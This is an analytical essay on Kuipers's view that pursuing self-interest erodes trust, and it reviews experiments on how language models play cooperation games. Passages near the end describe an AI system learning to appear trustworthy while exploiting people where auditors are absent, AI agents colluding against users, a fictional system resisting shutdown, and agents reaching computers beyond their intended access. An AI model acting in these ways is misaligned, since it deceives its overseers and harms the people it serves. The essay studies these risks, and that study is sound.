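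This is a good answer to the survey's scenario, but it does not remove the underlying conflict. Steering away from a pedestrian may put a passenger at greater risk, so "minimise the risk of injury" still needs a rule for weighing one person's risk against another's. Choosing a speed raises a milder version of the same question, because passengers save time while pedestrians bear much of the danger. Kuipers's wider model makes the tragic choice rarer and replaces a decision about whom to kill with one about how to share small risks, a decision societies already make when they set speed limits.

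### From single choices to a less trusting society

Kuipers thinks a bad game-theory model may be uniquely harmful because it can recommend deliberately exploiting a partner, whereas most bad models do harm by accident. If the utility function omits trustworthiness, the calculation treats a partner's trust only as an opportunity for gain.

Victims of exploitation stop trusting the person who exploited them, and their trust returns slowly, if at all. If only the exploiter's reputation suffered, exploitation would tend to correct itself, since exploiters would lose by it. But when exploitation becomes a common belief or custom, people grow wary of everyone, even those who have done nothing wrong. Kuipers treats trust as a shared resource and compares its loss to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a resource such as a shared pasture because each user gains from taking more while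 the harm falls on everyone.

In the trust game from Kuipers's lecture slides, Alice should invest only if her partner is more likely than not to share. Suppose 60 percent of the strangers she deals with are trustworthy. She invests every time, and each investment creates a gain of $25. If the proportion of trustworthy strangers falls to 45 percent and Alice knows it, she stops investing altogether. The gain is lost in every meeting, including those with the 45 percent who would have treated her fairly. A modest rise in exploitation can thus abruptly end much honest cooperation, although the loss would be more gradual if people differed in how much risk they would accept.

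A society that cooperates less has fewer resources, and Kuipers concludes that it may then fail to meet threats it could once have overcome.

### Companies run only for profit

Kuipers thinks this process can occur without AI as people usually understand it. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), he argues that corporations are artificial agents that already live among us. A corporation is a legal creation that can own property, sign contracts and face prosecution. It gathers information, makes plans and acts on them, so it meets the textbook definition of an intelligent agent. A large corporation is also distinct from the people in it; Apple, for example, dismissed its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. But Kuipers doubts that a corporation can be conscious and therefore feel the shame or guilt that restrains people. If it cannot,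 it has to rely on the consciences of its human members, which a goal of profit above all may override.

His example of an oversimplified goal is the economist Milton Friedman's 1970 essay *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. Friedman argued that managers work for the owners, so a manager who spends company money on social causes is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or employees and deciding how to use the proceeds, without having been elected to do so. People who want to support a cause can spend their own money. But he said companies should still obey the law and ethical custom, and compete without deception or fraud.

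Kuipers compares Friedman's position to the Prisoner's Dilemma with utilities that count only years in jail. The comparison is too simple, because a company that followed Friedman's rules could not cheat its partners whenever that was profitable. Kuipers also writes that Friedman criticised action for the local community as "hypocrisy", even when it served a firm's long-term interests. In fact, Friedman accepted such spending but objected to calling it social responsibility. Kuipers's own reading of American law in 2012 was fairly close to Friedman's view, since he concluded that directors may consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify doing so by long-term value to shareholders. For example, a company with large holdings of coastal property could justify spending money on climate change.

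Kuipers and Friedman differ more over power. The case for letting companies pursue profit assumes that many buyers and sellers compete and that none is large enough to dominate. Kuipers points out that a dominant company can raise prices or hold down wages, and may find it more profitable to manipulate the rules than to improve its products. Friedman's limits on the pursuit of profit offer little protection if companies help to write the law.

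In *Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, Kuipers connects the spread of Friedman's view to growing inequality. American productivity kept rising after the mid-1970s while typical workers' pay levelled off, and he argues that many people lost trust in the economy because they no longer expected to share in its growth. Friedman's view may partly explain why pay levelled off, but trade, technology and weaker unions also affected wages in these years, and the timing alone cannot show how much was due to a change in what executives believed.

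### Do people become what the model assumes?

The weakest premise in the argument is that people become less cooperative as self-interested models spread. The best-known test is *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), in which Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had Cornell students play single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. Economics majors, who learn such models, defected about 60 percent of the time, and other students about 39 percent. The gap nearly vanished when players could promise beforehand to cooperate. Among the other students, those further into their degrees cooperated more, but economics majors showed little such trend.

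Frank and his colleagues also asked students at the start and end of a term what they would do in situations such as finding lost money. Students became more cynical in a microeconomics class taught by a game theorist than in an astronomy class. This comes closer to showing that teaching has an effect, though it relies on what students said they would do. Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen left envelopes containing $10 in classrooms for *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* (1996). Economics students returned 56 percent of the envelopes left in their classes, while other students returned only 31 percent of those left in theirs.

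Selfish people may also be more likely to choose economics. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2003) tested this in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* by looking at whether students at the University of Zurich gave to two social funds. Economics students gave less because less generous people chose the subject, and studying it did not make them less generous. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose (2011) followed donations at the University of Washington in *Selection or Indoctrination*. They too found that economics majors were less generous from the start, but students from other subjects gave less after taking economics courses. *Does Studying Economics Make You Selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru, Halliday and Bowles, 2024) compared changes among students in four intermediate microeconomics courses with changes among students who took none of them. The courses had no discernible effect on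 how selfish students were or how selfish they thought others were.

The finding about students' beliefs is relevant to Kuipers's argument because people who expect others to be selfish have reason not to trust them. Together, the studies suggest that economics teaching has little or no effect on cooperation. They do not rule out a larger effect from a career in a company that rewards only profit, which is a much stronger influence than a one-term course.

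Kuipers's argument can also hold if people's characters stay the same. If a company or a piece of software chooses actions by maximizing its own reward, it will exploit trusting partners whenever it calculates that doing so will increase that reward, whatever its employees or users are like. People may fail to correct it, as most of the hospital's doctors failed to correct the biased scores. This makes the premise more plausible for automated decisions than for society at large, but we cannot tell from the student experiments how often such systems exploit people or how much trust is lost as a result.

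### Collapse and climate change

Kuipers cites Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) and Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) for the last step of his argument, from lost trust to a society in danger. Neither book makes loss of trust the main cause. Tainter argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, until the burdens of added complexity outweigh its benefits. Diamond emphasises environmental damage. Kuipers acknowledges in a footnote that scholars dispute whether societies collapse suddenly, and cites *Questioning Collapse* (2010), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, which stresses how past societies adapted and survived.

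Kuipers quotes a business scholar who uses the Easter Islander cutting down the last tree as an image of how online companies may destroy their users' trust. The example calls for caution. When J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues (2024) analysed the genomes of 15 earlier islanders in *Ancient Rapanui Genomes Reveal Resilience and Pre-European Contact with the Americas*, they found no sign of the population crash in the 1600s that the familiar story of collapse depends on. Kuipers's argument can hold without sudden collapses, since a society that loses trust may become poorer and less able to cope. The evidence on trust and growth supports this less dramatic claim better.

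Climate change is the threat that concerns Kuipers most. He thinks the world has already passed an earlier decision point at which a real solution might have been possible. Limiting the damage will require countries to make sacrifices while trusting others to do the same, and he expects some to exploit that trust. Kuipers writes in his 2023 article that industry created the climate threat by making decisions without considering their effect on the environment, and that decisions that ignore their effect on trust could similarly threaten society.

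Countries may not need to trust one another as much as Kuipers suggests. He credits trust and cooperation with keeping nuclear weapons in check so far. But the nuclear powers also feared retaliation, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites because they did not rely on promises alone. By Kuipers's own definition, cooperation under a credible threat is coerced. Climate agreements could likewise rely partly on monitoring and trade penalties, which would reduce the trust they need.

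## What the argument asks of AI systems

Kuipers's argument leads to four requirements for AI systems. A system's model of a decision should represent trustworthiness explicitly, because Kuipers does not expect it to emerge from calculations about future reward. The system should follow the norms of the society it works in, and its everyday behaviour should show that it deserves trust. It should also be able to reason with more than one model and notice when one has failed.

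In 2018, Kuipers gave a practical reason for holding robots to this standard. A robot that cannot meet the responsibilities of a member of society will lose the chance to take part in it. Its designer, manufacturer and owner will mind this loss even though the robot will not, and he thinks their concern is reason enough. He does not require robots to be moral agents that can truly take responsibility for what they do.

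### Norms and everyday behaviour

In Kuipers's account, a self-driving car earns trust by obeying traffic laws, signalling its intentions to pedestrians, taking turns and giving way when appropriate. Ordinary driving provides far more evidence of trustworthiness than rare emergencies do. Cars that share the same ethical knowledge can earn trust faster than people, since the behaviour of one is evidence about all the others. A fault in one is likewise evidence that the others have it. Kuipers's 2026 reading list includes a news report that Cruise, a robotaxi company, recalled 300 vehicles after a crash with a bus.

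However, an everyday record mostly shows what a system does when little is at stake. An agent that assigns a fixed bonus to trustworthiness will cooperate in small matters but defect when the gain from doing so exceeds the bonus.

Norms also have too many exceptions for engineers to list, and some decisions leave no time to deliberate. Kuipers therefore proposed a design that works at several speeds. The system stores cases, each recording a situation, an action, the result and a judgement of whether it was good or bad. If it meets two people in conflict, it quickly retrieves similar cases, perhaps a fight that ended in a killing and an argument that ended in agreement, and adapts the action that turned out well. Over time, it condenses groups of similar cases into rules, such as a ban on killing. When there is time after a decision, it reviews the consequences for everyone, as a utilitarian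 would, and stores what it has learned. It should also explain its decisions so that people can correct it.

If an AI system's judgements of good and bad leave out damage to trust, the system will learn the wrong lesson from its own experience. Kuipers listed as an open question whether a system could compute such judgements adequately, even after the event.

### Noticing that a model has failed

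According to *Trust and Cooperation*, most people can detect and correct a failing model, but designers seldom build this ability into AI systems. A program could apply Kuipers's test for the Prisoner's Dilemma and flag as suspect any model whose recommendation leads to an obviously bad result. In the 2023 game, it would calculate that both players will defect and receive 1 each, then find that each could have received 3. It could then look for something the model omits, such as a promise or a future meeting, or ask a person.

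The test would raise some false alarms, such as flagging the petrol stations' price war even if nothing were missing from the model. It would also miss failures that do not show up in the model's own numbers, such as the hospital algorithm's bias, which researchers found only when they compared its scores with patients' health.

### Climbing ropes and partners

How people should judge a system depends on what kind of thing it is. In 2023, Kuipers compared trusting an AI system's decisions with trusting a climbing rope. The rope makes no decisions, so a climber needs to know only whether it meets a fixed standard of strength. She checks it before the climb and then relies on it.

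The climber has to judge a human partner more broadly. She needs to know whether her partner can hold a fall (ability), cares what happens to her (benevolence) and will keep a promise when it becomes inconvenient (integrity). She relies on the partner's reputation and on what she has seen the partner do. Kuipers expected people to judge AI agents increasingly in these terms too, as the agents became more complex and had to defend subtler decisions.

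### Too much trust and too little

Kuipers uses data collection to show that both kinds of error are harmful. A customer may be glad that a bookseller remembers her purchases and suggests a new book. But data brokers combine records from websites, phones and cameras and sell the resulting profiles. The customer cannot judge whether the brokers or their clients are trustworthy, and can do little if they exploit her. Kuipers doubts that society should permit this trade unless it finds ways to define proper use and respond to abuse.

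But a society that trusts too little may be unable to use such data when it needs them. In an epidemic, a government may have to combine information about many people's movements. Kuipers wants agencies that handle such data to show very strong evidence that they can be trusted. He thinks this is possible because American laws on health and education records and the European Union's data protection law have partly achieved it. These laws also carry penalties, so people who rely on them are trusting enforcement as well as the agencies' good character.

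In 2018, Kuipers cited an experiment in which people trusted a robot in an emergency despite evidence that it was malfunctioning and giving bad advice. His argument therefore calls for people to match their trust in AI systems to the evidence, which will sometimes mean trusting them less.

### Rewarding trustworthiness

Kuipers's central proposal is to include trustworthiness in the utility function. In 2018, he left open how to write a utility measure that accounts for trust and long-term cooperation but is quick enough for a robot to use in real time. His later bonus for cooperating is quick to calculate, but using it requires knowing when an agent has cooperated. This is obvious in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but elsewhere an observer has to rely on signs such as complaints, ratings or the system's own reports.

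Suppose an AI system plays the 2023 game with a partner who cooperates. Cooperating pays 3 and defecting pays 5. An observer gives the system a bonus b if it appears to have cooperated and an equal penalty if it is caught defecting. Let d be the probability that the observer detects a defection. Cooperating is then worth 3 + b, and defecting is worth

5 + (1 − d)b − db = 5 + b − 2db

Cooperation is better only if the bonus b is greater than 1/d, where d is the fraction of defections the observer catches. The bonus must exceed 1 if the observer catches every defection, 2 if it catches half, and 10 if it catches a tenth. A designer can raise the bonus, but this also makes concealment more valuable, because a defector who escapes detection ends up 2b better off than one who is caught.

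A system that learns from such rewards may therefore learn only to look trustworthy. It might treat customers well where auditors check and exploit them elsewhere. Kuipers could reply that his bonus describes what an agent should care about, and that a system that cared about its partners would have no reason to deceive them. But designers who train a system by rewarding its behaviour can reward only the behaviour they observe. They would need to test the system where it could gain by exploiting people and detection seems unlikely, and to check the results with the people it deals with.

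If designers did build an AI system that always cooperated, people could exploit it, but it might still benefit society. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review experiments in which players who kept cooperating stabilised cooperation among more self-interested people. In mathematical models, a small fraction of unconditional cooperators can have the same effect, although this depends on how the rest of the population adapts.

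### Uncertain machines and incomplete contracts

Stuart Russell, whose textbook Kuipers quotes for the rule of maximizing expected utility, has since proposed a different remedy. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that engineers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine should instead try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what they are, and learn about them from people's behaviour.

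This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to defer to people. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the machine asks first, and the user allows the action only when it is good for her, the expected value is 6. A machine already certain of her preferences would gain nothing by asking.

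Russell's proposal addresses Kuipers's concern that the utility function someone writes down may be wrong, but it does not by itself protect the user's partners. If a prisoner cares only about her own sentence, a machine that has learned her preferences perfectly will advise her to testify. Russell recognises that a machine that serves only its owner may harm others, so he wants machines to consider everyone's preferences. Such machines need a way to weigh one person's preferences against another's, and Kuipers does not accept the utilitarian way.

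Kuipers assigned the 2019 paper *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* in his 2026 course. In it, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's objective to a contract, which cannot cover everything that might happen. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, although the contract does not mention vases, because the worker understands what the agreement implies. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems must be able to use a society's norms to fill the gaps in their stated objectives.

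This supports Kuipers's requirement that AI systems follow norms, even for someone who doubts his account of trust. It also shows why a trustworthiness bonus cannot replace knowledge of norms. Two guilty prisoners may regard silence as loyalty, while everyone else regards it as obstructing justice. A designer who rewards "cooperation" has to decide which of these norms applies. Norms can also be unjust, and a system that learns them well will learn the unjust ones too. Kuipers accepted in 2018 that robots would behave differently in different societies but did not pursue the matter.

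### How language models play the games

Researchers have begun to test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on the games that Kuipers discusses. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues reported on nine models playing a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player received 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 3 and the cooperator received nothing. Eight models defected almost every time, while GPT-4o, an older model, mixed the two actions.

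The researchers then told each model that the other player's decision-making was similar to its own by some percentage, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and collected ten decisions at each level. Six models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, switching to full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of its ten decisions at 80 percent similarity but in none at 100 percent.

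Many of the models explained their choices with a calculation. If the other player makes the same choice as you with probability s and otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2s points and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better if s is greater than one half. This reasoning treats your choice as evidence of what the other player will do. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational, since your choice does not cause the other player's. GPT-5.4 mini did not use this reasoning and defected because defection is the dominant action.

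Similarity was less effective at producing cooperation in a three-player public goods game, where only Gemini 3 Flash cooperated at high rates at 60 percent similarity or higher. The models also judged evidence poorly. Gemini and Claude cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma even when the researchers said that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemma 4 cooperated with a highly similar player, but when the researchers described the same scores as differences, it cooperated only if the difference was zero.

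*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to make cooperation advantageous. It collected more than 50,000 decisions from six models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. In the table, 0 percent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 percent is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rules of the game | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single round | 7% |
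| Changing partners, with extended records of past play | 23% |
| Changing partners, with each partner's own record only | 32% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator who can choose for the players | 70% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on actions | 80% |

The repeated-play result weakens Kuipers's objection that such cooperation requires implausible feats of memory and inference, since the models saw only the last three rounds. But the models made poor use of reputation, which he considers important for judging trustworthiness. When partners changed, they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Contracts and mediators worked better, but they work by reducing each player's vulnerability, so their success is not evidence of trust in Kuipers's sense.

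Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users switched to the models that earned more. In single-round games, the average payoff fell from 7 percent to 2 percent. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, it rose to at least 99 percent. Competition among self-interested agents can weaken or strengthen cooperation, depending on the rules.

In both experiments, the researchers told the models to maximize their own points. The results therefore show how models act when given a self-interested goal, but show little about what they would do without one. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that left this goal out. Groups of seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 before dividing them equally. Agents could also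 join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

Agents running Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.71 tokens on average, slightly more than the human average of 18.3 in the study that inspired the experiment. Those running o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed only 5.39. The other reasoning models averaged between 9 and 13 tokens, and the other conventional models between 13 and 15. These models are now old, and Tewolde and colleagues later found that newer models defected with or without such reasoning. However, they had told the models to maximize points, so the two results are hard to compare.

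When told to be selfish, language models behave much like Kuipers's selfish maximizers in single games. Without that instruction, the older models ranged from generous to selfish. These results support his emphasis on the goals people give AI systems, but they do not show that such systems are selfish by nature.

Cooperation between AI agents can also be harmful. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties. Designers who reward agents for cooperating must therefore decide whose trust the agents have to respect.

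### Intelligence and power

In 2012, Kuipers called the risks of a robot takeover or of the "Singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, "very small". He thought people should pay more attention to corporations. Ten years later, in *Trust and Cooperation*, he discussed superintelligent AI among existential threats but still doubted the usual forecast. He noted that people who expect an intelligence explosion stress exponential growth and say less about the limited resources that slow it or the small differences that make the future hard to predict. He saw the danger in "super-power" instead. For example, people might give control of nuclear weapons to a system less intelligent than a human.

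This warning is useful because limits on what a system can control offer protection even if nobody knows how intelligent it is. Kuipers had earlier mentioned SkyNet, the computer in *Terminator 2* that runs a nuclear arsenal with "a perfect operational record" until its operators try to switch it off. Such a record might justify trusting a rope, but it is little evidence of how an agent will act when its goals conflict with those of its operators.

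Intelligence and power are harder to separate than Kuipers suggests. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, work in large teams and solve open problems in mathematics. An agent with enough skill in software may gain access to computers that nobody meant it to control, so designers cannot limit its power just by deciding what to connect it to.

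Kuipers's 2023 remark that AI systems use decision models that are "relatively simple compared with the complexity of human thought" now needs qualification. He thought that people, unlike AI systems, use several models of the same situation and consider which one fits. Some language models now do part of this. When Kundu and colleagues told the model Kimi K2.6 that the other player was 50 percent similar, it compared the usual case for defection with the calculation based on similarity. It cooperated in one trial and defected in another. But the models that cooperated because of coin tosses did not detect that their calculation did not fit the situation, so Kuipers's concern about undetected failures of decision models still applies.

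He said that the rope comparison held only "for the time being". It no longer fits agents that can plan, work with others and respond to how people test them. Their ability is now fairly easy to measure, but evidence of their benevolence and integrity has to come from situations in which they could gain by exploiting someone.
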